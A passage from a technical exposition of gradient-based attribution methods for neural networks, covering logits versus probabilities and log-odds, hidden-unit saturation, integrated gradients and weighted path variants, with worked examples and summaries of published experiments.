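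Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme shift. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit k is p_k − t_k, where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so if the last layer is linear, plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors. That sum starts at a random value, usually small, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. With many classes, the average logit then hardly varies, and the logit of c behaves like a comparison between c and the average class. This may be why Eriksson and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps of a single logit looked almost identical to maps that also subtracted the average of the other classes. For an input pair, though, the relevant comparison is between c and the class predicted at x₀.

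Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients look so orderly when they could be almost anything. If all classes are equally common, one can treat exp(z_c(x)) as proportional to the probability density of image x within class c. The logit's gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of class c. They tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. When they trained the network so that the implied density matched real images better, its gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, although accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. A clear heat map of a logit may therefore show what images of a class look like, including features that the rival class shares.

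### Logit differences

Adding g to every logit leaves z_c − z_r unchanged, because g cancels. The difference equals log(p_c/p_r), so the probabilities determine it. In the three-class example, cat's logit minus dog's is −5 + 12u + 3v. It rises by 15 between the two inputs, and the gradient at any input gives the correct contributions to that rise, 12 from u and 3 from v.

This output requires choosing a rival class, and for an input pair the natural choice is the class predicted at x₀. Choosing fox instead would again give u a negative share.

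One can avoid the choice by comparing cat with all the other classes together, using the log-odds log(p_c/(1 − p_c)). With more than two classes, however, this quantity is not linear even if every logit is, because it equals

z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k)

Cat's log-odds rise by 9.99 from x₀ to x₁. The log-odds tangent, which was exact for two classes, estimates a rise of 15.0 when taken at x₀, where dog is the main rival, and 1.09 when taken at x₁, where fox is. The first estimate is 50% too high and the second is 89% too low.

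Switching from the probability to the log-odds also leaves the ranking of the features at each input unchanged, because it only removes the factor p_c(1 − p_c) that multiplies the weighted contrast between c and its rivals. Changing the ranking at an endpoint requires changing the contrast, for instance by comparing c with a single rival.

### Before or after the softmax

Simonyan and colleagues generated images to maximise the score of a class, and they preferred scores from before the softmax because a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. They wanted the images to concentrate on the class itself, and maximising the probability gave less striking images. This reason is unrelated to saturation, and for an input pair it favours including the other classes, since a fall in the rival's score is part of why the prediction changed. Miglani and colleagues report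 that the developers of DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input through the network, recommend outputs from before the softmax to avoid its saturation.

Lerma and Lucas argue for explaining the probability in most cases. Besides the possibility of shifting all the logits, they point out that training compares the correct answers with probabilities. If c is the correct class and L = −log p_c is the loss, then

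∇L = −∇p_c/p_c

The gradient of one probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss, whereas the gradient of one logit omits the effects through the other logits. They recommend probabilities for methods that collect gradients along a path, but accept that logits may suit methods with vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. Gradient × difference also has vanishing gradients at a confident prediction, so logits may suit it too.

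Neither objection to single logits applies to the log-odds. Adding g to every logit does not change the log-odds. ∇L is −(1 − p_c) times the gradient of the log-odds, so that gradient gives every feature's effect on the loss, up to a common factor.

Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities. In their example, Grad-CAM maps of the probability and the log-probability were almost indistinguishable, as expected, because the two gradients are parallel and the maps are normalised. The choice did affect RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of inputs. The log-probability gradient is the probability gradient divided by p_c, and p_c varies along the series, so the choice changes how much each input contributes.

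### Measured comparisons

Eriksson and colleagues altered images in small steps along different gradients, using nine ImageNet networks and changing each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the gradient of the logit was better at increasing the logit, while following the gradient of the probability was better at increasing the probability and also increased the accuracy.

They also ran their blurring test on bird images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. When only the top two classes were counted, this second class had an average probability of 0.288. Keeping only the regions that its Grad-CAM map marked as positive raised this to 0.461 with the logit's map and 0.759 with the probability's map. The probability's map did better, but the test favours it by measuring success by relative probability. The classifier was also unsure about these images,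 so we can learn little from them about pairs of confident predictions.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing an input pair in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They stamped a pattern, called a trigger, on some training images and relabelled those images as one target class. The trained networks assigned almost every stamped image to that class but still classified most clean images correctly. A stamped image and its clean version therefore usually receive different predictions, and only the trigger can account for the difference. Yang and colleagues explained the prediction for the stamped image, replaced the highest-attribution pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image, and checked whether the network still predicted the target class. They also measured how much of the trigger the selected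 pixels covered.

They tested nine attribution methods on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet:

- Methods that average gradients between a baseline and the image generally did better with logits.
- Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better at undoing the misclassification with probabilities.
- Methods based on gradients at or near the image gave mixed results on undoing the misclassification, but located the trigger better with logits.

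Yang and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in plots. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. They attribute this to the softmax spreading probability over more classes, but their datasets also differ in image size and content, and a confident prediction leaves little probability for the other classes.

For the plain gradient, this benchmark cannot measure the harm from output saturation, because it uses only the ranking of the pixels and p(1 − p) scales every pixel equally. Unless rounding interferes, any difference in results between explaining the logit and explaining the probability must come from the contrast with other classes. Saturation can affect methods that average gradients, because p(1 − p) varies between the inputs they average. Yang and colleagues describe their later experiments inconsistently. According to the main text, the averaging methods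 explained logits, but according to an appendix, they explained probabilities, so it is unclear which output the final comparison of methods used.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the factor 1 − p in a different problem, that of finding the training documents behind a language model's answer. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. One method scored a document by the dot product of its loss gradient with the gradient for a question. These gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters instead of its input, but the gradient of −log p for a token is still 1 − p times the gradient of its negative log-odds. A document's gradient combines many tokens, so this factor can shrink the contribution of tokens that state the fact if the model predicts them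 confidently.

In one setting, each fact had 50 supporting documents, and the training data included decoys that resembled the questions. With log-probabilities, the 50 highest-ranked documents included on average 1% of the supporting documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and also scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. On an existing benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Using log-odds in a method called TRAK increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%. The factor 1 − p only rescales each token's gradient, but it differs between tokens, so adding up the gradients changes the ranking of the documents, much as averaging over input pairs can change the ranking of features.

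*GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit rather than the log-probability because the log-probability's gradient vanishes as the prediction becomes confident. Shi and colleagues did not test the log-probability. Their method is for classifiers that combine several kinds of data, such as images and tables, when some of the data are missing. It makes a first-order estimate of how the predicted class's logit would change if the network's representation of an image patch or table entry became zero, and reduces the network's attention to parts with low scores.

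They are right about the size of the gradient, but that size should matter little in four of their six benchmarks. When an input has more than three parts, GAUGE subtracts the mean of the scores and divides by their standard deviation. This cancels the factor 1 − p unless the scores are extremely small. The two outputs would then differ mainly in whether they contrast the predicted class with the others. The experiments with GAUGE do not compare the two outputs.

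### Log-odds and probability

An exact explanation of the log-odds does not explain the probability. Increasing the log-odds by one unit raises the probability by 0.011 if the log-odds start at −5, by 0.245 if they start at −0.5, and by 0.004 if they start at 5.

In the earlier example, three features contribute 6, 5 and −1 to a rise in the log-odds from −5 to 5, whatever order they change in. But the third feature's effect on the probability depends on the order. It lowers the probability by 0.004 if it changes first or last, and by 0.231 if it changes between the other two, so its contribution of −1 to the log-odds doesn't correspond to any single change in probability.

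The log-odds also keep rising after the probability has almost stopped changing. If the log-odds at x₁ were 15 instead of 5, half the total rise of 20 would occur after the probability had passed 0.993. A feature that contributed 10 of those 20 units would receive half the credit, yet returning it alone to its value at x₀ would lower the probability by less than 0.007.

Log-odds suit a user who wants to know what makes the classifier favour one class over another. A user who asks why the probability rose from near 0 to near 1 gets an explanation of the log-odds instead, and may not realise it. Wang and Wang note that classifiers built with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually omit the final softmax. Explanation tools such as Captum therefore often explain the logit, even with methods designed for the probability. Wang and Wang recommend stating whether an explanation describes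 the logit or the probability.

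## Saturation inside the network

In a network with hidden layers, even the log-odds can flatten, because hidden units saturate too. A ReLU has a slope of zero whenever its input is negative, and tanh and sigmoid units level off at both ends. A saturated hidden unit can change how features rank by slope, because it shrinks the slopes of only the features that act through it, whereas saturation at a two-class output shrinks every feature's slope by the same factor.

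### A two-feature example

Take a two-class classifier with the log-odds

z = −5 + 10·min(1, 2x₁) + 0.5x₂

In this example, the subscripts number the features, and the two inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The term min(1, 2x₁) rises until x₁ reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. A network can produce it with one ReLU, since min(1, 2x₁) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x₁). This ReLU is on while x₁ is below 0.5 and off above it.

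Between the two inputs the log-odds rise from −5 to 5.5 and the probability rises from 0.007 to 0.996. Each feature has its own term in the formula, so x₁ contributes 10 to the log-odds and x₂ contributes 0.5, whichever changes first. Gradient × difference gives these shares:

| Gradient used | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At (0, 0) | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| At (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
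| Average along the line | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

At (1, 1) the hidden unit is off, so the gradient explanation gives x₂ all the credit, even though x₁ matters far more. Returning x₁ alone to 0 lowers the probability from 0.996 to 0.011, while returning x₂ alone to 0 lowers it only to 0.993. Rescaling the shares to the correct total repaired the errors in logistic regression, but it makes the explanation worse here because it credits x₂ with the whole 10.5.

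At (0, 0) the ranking is right, but the share of x₁ is twice its true contribution because the tangent keeps rising after the unit has switched off. The size of this error depends on where the corner lies. If the term were min(1, 10x₁), both predictions would stay the same, but the gradient at (0, 0) would give x₁ a share of 100. Averaging the two endpoint gradients gives the correct 10 in the original example only because the corner is exactly halfway along the line. With min(1, 10x₁), the average is 50.

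A smooth function can produce the same errors. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope is 0.034 at x = 1, about thirty times too small to account for the rise, and 5 at x = 0, about five times too large. A feature that acts through such a function has a nonzero slope at the flat end, but the slope is so small that a much less important feature can still outrank it.

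Second derivatives do not recover the missing feature, x₁. Near (1, 1) the log-odds are exactly linear, so all their second derivatives are zero. The log-probability has a nonzero Hessian there, −p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ, but its entries for x₁ are zero because the first entry of ∇z is zero.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes using the Hessian to explain language models, arguing that it remains informative where gradients vanish. One of its examples is log(1 + e^u), where u is a weighted sum of the inputs. The slope of this function is almost zero when u is far below zero, but so is its second derivative. Between u = −10 and u = 5 the function rises by 5.0. The first-order estimate of this rise from u = −10 is 0.0007, and adding the second-order term increases it only to 0.006. The Taylor formula the paper cites is exact with the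 Hessian at a particular point between the two inputs, but HETA uses the Hessian at the input itself. HETA also measures how the prediction changes when it masks a word, and this part can detect a word whose derivatives are all zero.

### Saturation in trained networks

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave the best-known evidence that trained networks flatten in this way. They studied GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. For each of thirty randomly chosen ImageNet images, they scaled every pixel by a factor α, from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and recorded the probability of the class the network predicted for the original. Every curve flattened as α increased, most of them at about α = 0.2, so for most images the last 80% of the brightness added little to the probability.

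The softmax explains only part of this flattening. Some images ended with a probability well below 1, where the softmax is still fairly steep, and their curves flattened too. The logit of the top class also flattened. That is weak evidence by itself, because the logits of rival classes might still have been falling. But Sundararajan and colleagues also compared the activations in intermediate layers at each α with those at full brightness, and found that the activations levelled off as well. If the activations hardly change, the differences between logits are unlikely to change much either.

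In a ReLU network without bias terms, every logit would grow in proportion to α. The flat logits must therefore depend on GoogLeNet's biases or on layers that normalise activations. They also reflect the choice of inputs, since scaling an image changes only its brightness and a good classifier should recognise a dim photograph. The curves show that logits can be flat around a confidently classified image, but not how far the flat region extends towards a photograph of something else.

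Flatness can make a gradient explanation misleading, as one of Sundararajan and colleagues' images shows. GoogLeNet gave the image a probability of 0.9938 for "reflex camera", yet most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blackened those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the pixels with large gradients were still outside the camera. The gradient may well have described the effect of small changes to those pixels correctly, but the network did not need them to recognise a camera. At low values of α, where the probability was rising steeply, the largest gradients were on the camera.

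A later blog post about this research, *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science), measures the failure on another image. A network of the same design assigned "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961, and the curve was flat from about α = 0.2. Gradient × input highlighted pixels below a bridge, and its attributions summed to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 1/22,000 of the probability.

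Most of that shortfall comes from the softmax. At this probability, p(1 − p) is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing the sum by it gives 1.2, the total that gradient × input would have given for the log-odds. The image's log-odds are 10.2, and a black image's are negative because its probability is close to 0, so the true rise is more than 10.2. Gradient × input would therefore still have missed at least 88% of the rise in log-odds. Some of this remaining error may come from a change in the main rival class along the way, but the flat intermediate layers in GoogLeNet suggest that hidden units cause much of it.

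Sundararajan and colleagues found a clearer case in a long short-term memory (LSTM) language model, which reads words in order and uses sigmoid and tanh units to update a running memory. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. This puts p(1 − p) almost at its maximum of 0.25, so output saturation was negligible. But the gradient scores of the four preceding words totaled only 0.003, and the score of "more", the obvious clue, was slightly negative. Integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient along the line from a baseline to the input, gave "more" a score of 0.66.

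The length of the flat region varied between networks. When Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the word vectors of twenty passages, the language model's predictions had generally levelled off by α = 1. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, the curves for 25 molecules were flat only between about α = 0.9 and α = 1, so a modest step back towards the baseline would have left the flat region.

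Blank gradient maps can have causes other than saturation in the hidden layers. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explained ten images of the handwritten digit 0, five that a small network classified with the highest confidence and five with the lowest. Saliency and gradient × input maps were blank for the high-confidence images, but IG maps were not. Raskutti and colleagues attribute the blank maps to saturation in the final layer. They had rescaled each map to the same variance, which would normally make even a very faint pattern visible, so the computed gradients were probably exactly zero. The likely cause is the rounding of probabilities close to 1, and explaining the log-odds instead might have fixed it.

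### How training can produce flat units

Researchers already knew that saturated units slow training, which also uses gradients, so finding so much saturation in an accurate network was surprising. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features become flat only after the network has learned those features well.

The two-feature example shows how this could happen. Suppose the 2 in min(1, 2x₁) is a trainable weight w, and the network trains on the input (1, 1), whose correct label is positive. At w = 0.5, the hidden unit is on, the log-odds are 0.5 and their slope with respect to x₁ is 5. Increasing w raises the log-odds, so gradient descent increases w. As w approaches 1, the log-odds approach 5.5 and the slope approaches 10. Once w passes 1, the unit is off at this input, so the slope with respect to x₁ is zero and this example has no further effect on w. Training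 on other examples with x₁ = 0.5 could still increase w until it reached 2.

In this sequence, the slope at (1, 1) is largest just before it drops to zero, and it drops because the network has learned to use x₁. If the unit had been off for every training example from the start, w would never have changed. A zero slope in a trained network can therefore mean that a feature has already had its full effect, though an irrelevant feature also has a zero slope.

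Sundararajan and colleagues did not track gradients during training, so this remains a hypothesis. They also describe inputs in the saturated stage as far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. However, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that the boundary moves closer to both training and test images during training, even after error rates are already low.

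Both observations can be true, because the distance to the boundary depends on the direction. An image can be far from the boundary in the direction of dimming but very close to it in the direction of a carefully chosen pixel change. The gradient at a confidently classified image is then small in the first direction and larger in the second. This would explain why an endpoint gradient can look like a normal explanation while highlighting features that have little to do with the difference between two inputs, as it does with x₂ in the example.

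### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution of each pixel for a trained image classifier. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this problem by setting the weights of small LSTMs by hand, so that how they computed their answers was known. Hao explained only logits, which rules out saturation at the softmax.

One network decided whether a string of letters contained an a followed later by a b, or one of three similar pairs. In the string "accb", only the a and the b matter. The network counted letters and pairs, and each count increased in steps of tanh(u), where Hao could choose u. Raising u made the tanh units flatter without changing the network's classifications. For a single unit whose input goes from 0 to 1, the first-order estimate from the upper end is u(1 − tanh²u):

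| u | True increase | Estimate from the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.537 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.0054 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.0000036 |

The explanations of "accb" followed the same pattern. At u = 8, gradient × input gave every letter a score of zero, although the logit had not fallen. IG still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, but its scores differed noticeably between u = 8, 16 and 64, even though tanh(u) differs by less than 0.001 among these networks. The networks behave almost identically on whole letters, but IG also depends on the fractional letters along the line from the baseline, where their behavior differs.

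Hao also deleted letters in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured what share had to be removed before none of the four pairs remained. With u at a mild 0.7, the average over 100 strings was 47.5% for IG, 65.7% for gradient × input and 64.3% for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's value back through the network. The best possible result was 42.7%, and random deletion took 96.1%. IG's advantage depended on how the network worked. In a second network that solved the same task by a different mechanism, all three methods did about as badly as random deletion.

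Saturation affected LRP in another way. Hao tested LRP on a network that added to a counter for each a and subtracted from it for each b. After equal numbers of a's and b's, the counter returned almost to zero, and LRP could give every letter up to that point a score of zero. This happened more often as Hao saturated the gates, the sigmoid units that control the memory. It occurred in 0.2% of 1,000 strings with gates at 0.982, and in 99.8% with gates within 0.00001 of 1.

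The results were reversed in a network that predicted the next closing bracket. LRP highlighted the matching opening bracket, while saliency, gradient × input and IG gave zero to every symbol. Exact IG scores satisfy completeness, so they can't all be zero if the output changes. The network's tanh units were extremely steep near zero and flat elsewhere, and the points where Hao sampled the gradient probably missed the steep part. Across all the networks, only gradient × input and IG on the counting task fully matched Hao's expectations.

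Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, ran similar tests on small feed-forward networks. One hand-built network output 1 if all ten of its true-or-false features were true, and −1 otherwise. To find the correct attribution, they compared each input with one that had the opposite output and divided the difference in output equally among the features that differed. IG and DeepLIFT made no errors. Gradient × input had a mean squared error of 0.094. If all combinations of features are equally common, giving every feature a score of zero would produce an error of 0.092, so gradient × input probably gave scores of zero for nearly every input. This is expected because when several features are false, making one of them true does not change the output.

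A companion network output 1 if any feature was true. Gradient × input had an error of 3.287 on this network, far more than attributions of zero could produce, so the slopes must have been much too steep. In networks that Lee and colleagues trained on these two tasks, its error was 0.066, against 0.033 to 0.045 for IG and DeepLIFT. Gradient × input was still worse, but the hand-built networks exaggerated the difference.

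Gradients can also fail for reasons other than saturation. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient-based rankings of transformer components with the damage from disabling each component. The correlation was 0.72 when the task was to reverse a sequence, but only 0.27 when it was to sort one. The gradients overrated components in early layers, whereas saturation in those components would have made their gradients too small. Ye attributes the failure to redundancy, because disabling the overrated components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from disabling each one alone.

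A hidden unit can also stay off along the whole line between two inputs. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that computes max(0, 0.9x₁ − x₂). Its output is zero everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so endpoint gradients and IG can both assign zero to each feature. But changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output to 0.9, and then changing x₂ from 0 to 1 brings it back to zero. Attributions of 0.9 and −0.9 also add up to the true difference, so completeness cannot determine which set of attributions is better.

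Lee and colleagues built a network with conflicts of this kind and counted the cancelled effects as part of the correct answer. Gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT all had an error of 0.175. A slower method that measured the output for many combinations of features had an error of 0.055.

Such conflicts appear to be common in trained networks. Dejl and colleagues found that an average of 49% of the units in their feed-forward networks were involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss. The practical effect was smaller than this figure suggests. On seven tabular datasets, they measured how badly each method's attributions predicted the effect of altering an input. IG's error was at most 7% lower than that of gradient × input, and it was no lower on two of the datasets. A method they designed to account for conflicts reduced the error by up to about a fifth. These alterations need not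 move an input all the way to the opposite prediction, so the test may understate an endpoint gradient's error over the full distance between two inputs.

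## Averaging the gradient along a path

An endpoint gradient misses the stretch between the two inputs where the output does most of its rising. The method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed under the name integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over the whole line instead. The share of feature i is

IGᵢ = Δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + tΔ)/∂xᵢ dt

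This is gradient × difference with the average slope in place of the endpoint slope. Completeness follows from the exact identity for the line between two inputs. Adding up the shares and moving the sum inside the integral gives

Σᵢ IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + tΔ)·Δ dt = f(x₁) − f(x₀)

This holds however far apart the inputs are and however curved the function is. The proof also covers ReLU networks, as long as the line crosses their corners without running along one, because the slope at a few isolated points doesn't affect an integral.

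Completeness implies a weaker property that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If two inputs differ in one feature and receive different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. A gradient taken at one endpoint violates sensitivity whenever the feature's slope there is zero.

In the two-feature example with a hidden unit that switches off halfway, the shares of the rise in probability are:

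| Gradient used | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At (0, 0) | 0.133 | 0.003 | 0.136 |
| At (1, 1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Average along the line (IG) | 0.964 | 0.025 | 0.989 |

On the first half of the line, the log-odds rise at a rate of 20.5, and x₁ accounts for 20 of that, so IG assigns 20/20.5 of the rise in probability from 0.007 to 0.995 to x₁. On the second half, the hidden unit is off, and x₂ gets the remaining rise of 0.001. The shares add up to the true change, and nearly all of it goes to x₁.

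IG still attributes 0.025 to x₂, although changing x₂ alone raises the probability by only 0.004 if it changes before x₁ and 0.003 if it changes afterwards. The two features change together along the line, so x₂ is still changing when the probability is near 0.5, where a small increase in the log-odds has a large effect on the probability. The extra credit comes from inputs such as (0.25, 0.25), which are not part of the pair.

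### How many steps the average needs

Software approximates the integral with gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and average the gradients at the far end of each step. With m = 1, the only gradient is the one at x₁, and the method reduces to gradient × difference. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes this for an all-zero baseline.

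How quickly the approximation improves depends on whether the steps are fine enough to sample the steep stretch. For a single feature that moves the log-odds from −5 to 5, the trapezoid rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, gives:

| Steps | Estimated change in probability (true change 0.987) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 1.283 |
| 3 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 0.992 |

With two steps, the estimate is too high because it applies the curve's steepest slope to half of the line. With four, the points are 2.5 units of log-odds apart, which is close enough to follow the curve. More confident pairs need more steps. Between −8 and 8, where the true change is 0.999, four steps give 1.143 and eight give 1.001.

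Ten units of log-odds spread evenly over the line is an easy case. In the two-feature example, replacing min(1, 2x₁) with min(1, 10x₁) puts almost the entire rise in the first tenth of the line. If IG uses eight steps and takes the gradient at the end of each, the first gradient is at t = 0.125, where the hidden unit is already off. IG then gives x₁ no credit and x₂ all of it, and the total is 0.003 instead of 0.989. The same thing probably happened in Hao's bracket-matching network.

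Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the shares within 5% of the true difference, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum with the true difference and adding steps if they disagree. This check would expose the failure with eight steps, but it would miss errors that cancel, such as when one feature's share is too large by the same amount that another's is too small.

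### Large gradients where the output is flat

Miglani and colleagues found that in three image classifiers, gradients from the flat part of the line dominate the average, even though the output changes most on the steep part. They applied IG to the logit of the correct class for 2,500 ImageNet images, with a uniform baseline image and 200 steps. They then split each line at the first point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and calculated the shares separately for the steep part before that point and the flat part after it.

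| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the split, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Norm of the flat part's shares, relative to the steep part's | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity between the two parts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity between the steep part and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity between the flat part and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

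The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Cosine similarity is 1 for two sets of shares in the same proportions and 0 for two sets with no overall agreement. The flat part covers a tenth of the rise in the logit, but it has the larger norm in all three networks, and the complete IG map is more similar to it than to the steep part. Moving the split to 99% of the rise reduced the ratio of the norms, but it was still 1.57 for Inception-v3.

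The output can stay flat along the line even where the gradient is large, because the slope along the line is the dot product ∇f·Δ, which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. The pixels' positive and negative shares then cancel. Suppose that on the flat part, 10,000 pixels have shares, of which half are 0.01 and half are −0.01. These shares add up to zero but have a norm of 1. If 100 pixels each have a share of 0.05 on the steep part, those shares add up to 5 but have a norm of only 0.5. The flat part then has twice the norm of the steep part but contributes nothing to the total.

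*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in image classifiers. In one of its examples, the slope along the line is close to zero from t = 0.3 onward, but the gradient stays large. The paper attributes this to the shape of the function near the line, where every point has some images very close to it with much higher scores and others with much lower scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that the gradients were correlated from one point on the line to the next, so they accumulate when averaged. Averaging would remove most of them if their directions were unrelated.

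Checking completeness cannot reveal this problem, because the shares involved cancel. But cancelling shares can also be correct. The function x₁ − x₂ is flat along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and IG gives the features shares of 1 and −1. These are correct because returning x₁ alone to 0 lowers the output by 1, and returning x₂ alone to 0 raises it by 1. It therefore takes experiments to determine whether the flat part of an image classifier's line contains real opposing effects or noise.

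Miglani and colleagues ran two tests. To test the ranking of pixels, they blanked them out from the highest share of the attribution to the lowest, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area means a better ranking. To test stability, they added slight random noise to each image and recorded the largest change in the shares relative to their original size.

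| | Steep part | Full IG | Flat part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area between curves, Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| Area between curves, ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| Area between curves, VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |
| Change under noise, Inception-v3 | 0.534 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| Change under noise, ResNet-50 | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.915 |
| Change under noise, VGG-19 | 0.597 | 0.712 | 0.896 |

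The flat part contains information, since a worthless ranking would give an area of about zero. But it ranks pixels worse than the steep part does, and including it moderately lowers the full map's quality. Using only the steep part increased the area by 11% to 17%.

These experiments explained a logit. Explaining the probability instead would multiply each gradient by roughly p(1 − p), the factor that ruins endpoint estimates. The same factor helps when gradients are averaged along the line, because it shrinks them wherever the probability is close to 0 or 1 and leaves those on the steep stretch comparatively large. For a pair of confident, opposite predictions, it shrinks the gradients at both ends. Miglani and colleagues caution that the softmax does not solve the problem in general, because an output can also level off at an intermediate probability, where the factor is large.

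### Removing or down-weighting the flat part

Miglani and colleagues turned their analysis into a method, Split IG, which keeps only the part of the line before the logit completes 90% of its rise. The shares add up to 90% of the true difference, so dividing them by 0.9 restores completeness. The steep-part column of the table above shows the gains.

Split IG suits a comparison with a blank image, where the output often starts rising almost immediately. Between two confident predictions, the output is flat at both ends of the line, but Split IG removes only the end near x₁. If the log-odds rise evenly from −5 to 5, it discards the last 29% of the line but keeps the first 29%, which contributes just as little to the change in probability. If the two inputs were swapped, it would discard the other stretch instead.

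A weight that varies along the line avoids this asymmetry. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each gradient by g′(t), the slope of the output g(t) = f(x₀ + tΔ) along the line:

IDGᵢ = Δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + tΔ)/∂xᵢ · g′(t) dt

Gradients on a flat stretch then contribute almost nothing, wherever the stretch is. Integrated decision gradients (IDG) also concentrates its samples where the output rises. It first records the output at evenly spaced points, then divides the gradient calculations among the intervals in proportion to how much the output rises in each. In one example, 31 of 50 gradients fell in the first fifth of the line, where the logit went from 0 to 7.2. With even spacing, IDG needed about 600 steps to produce a map of similar quality.

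Walker and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Their deletion test blackens pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and averages the predicted class's probability along the way, so lower scores are better. On ResNet-101, IG scored 0.181, Split IG 0.148 and IDG 0.108. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image, and higher scores are better. On that test, IG scored 0.498, Split IG 0.535 and IDG 0.592. IDG was also the best of the five methods on the other two networks.

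Walker and colleagues credit the weighting for this improvement and describe the effect of the sampling on ordinary IG as minor, but their own comparison suggests that the sampling mattered more than that. On the deletion test, the weighting alone improved IG's score from 0.167 to 0.135, the sampling alone improved it to 0.146, about two-thirds as much, and both together improved it to 0.110. One likely reason is that the algorithm rounds the number of gradients in each interval. With 50 gradients, an interval with less than 1% of the rise gets none, so the sampling also discards flat stretches.

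The weighting comes at the cost of completeness. Adding up the shares gives

Σᵢ IDGᵢ = ∫₀¹ g′(t)² dt

which generally differs from f(x₁) − f(x₀). For log-odds that rise evenly from −5 to 5, the shares of the change in probability add up to 1.67 instead of 0.987, and the sum would be larger still if the rise took up less of the line. Walker and colleagues state that IDG satisfies the same axioms as IG, including completeness. Their proof switches the variable of integration from the position on the line to the output, but leaves out how fast the features change with respect to the new variable. Rescaling the shares fixes the total, and tests that use only the ranking of the pixels are unaffected.

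Rescaling does not help when features oppose each other. Walker and colleagues take as an axiom that a point should contribute nothing if the output is flat along the path there. By that rule, both features of x₁ − x₂ get a share of zero on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), even though x₁ raises the output by 1 and x₂ lowers it by 1.

### Changing the path

Completeness does not depend on the line being straight. For any smooth path γ(t) from x₀ to x₁, the shares

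aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

add up to f(x₁) − f(x₀), by the same proof. One can therefore look for a path that avoids large, irrelevant gradients, instead of removing them afterwards.

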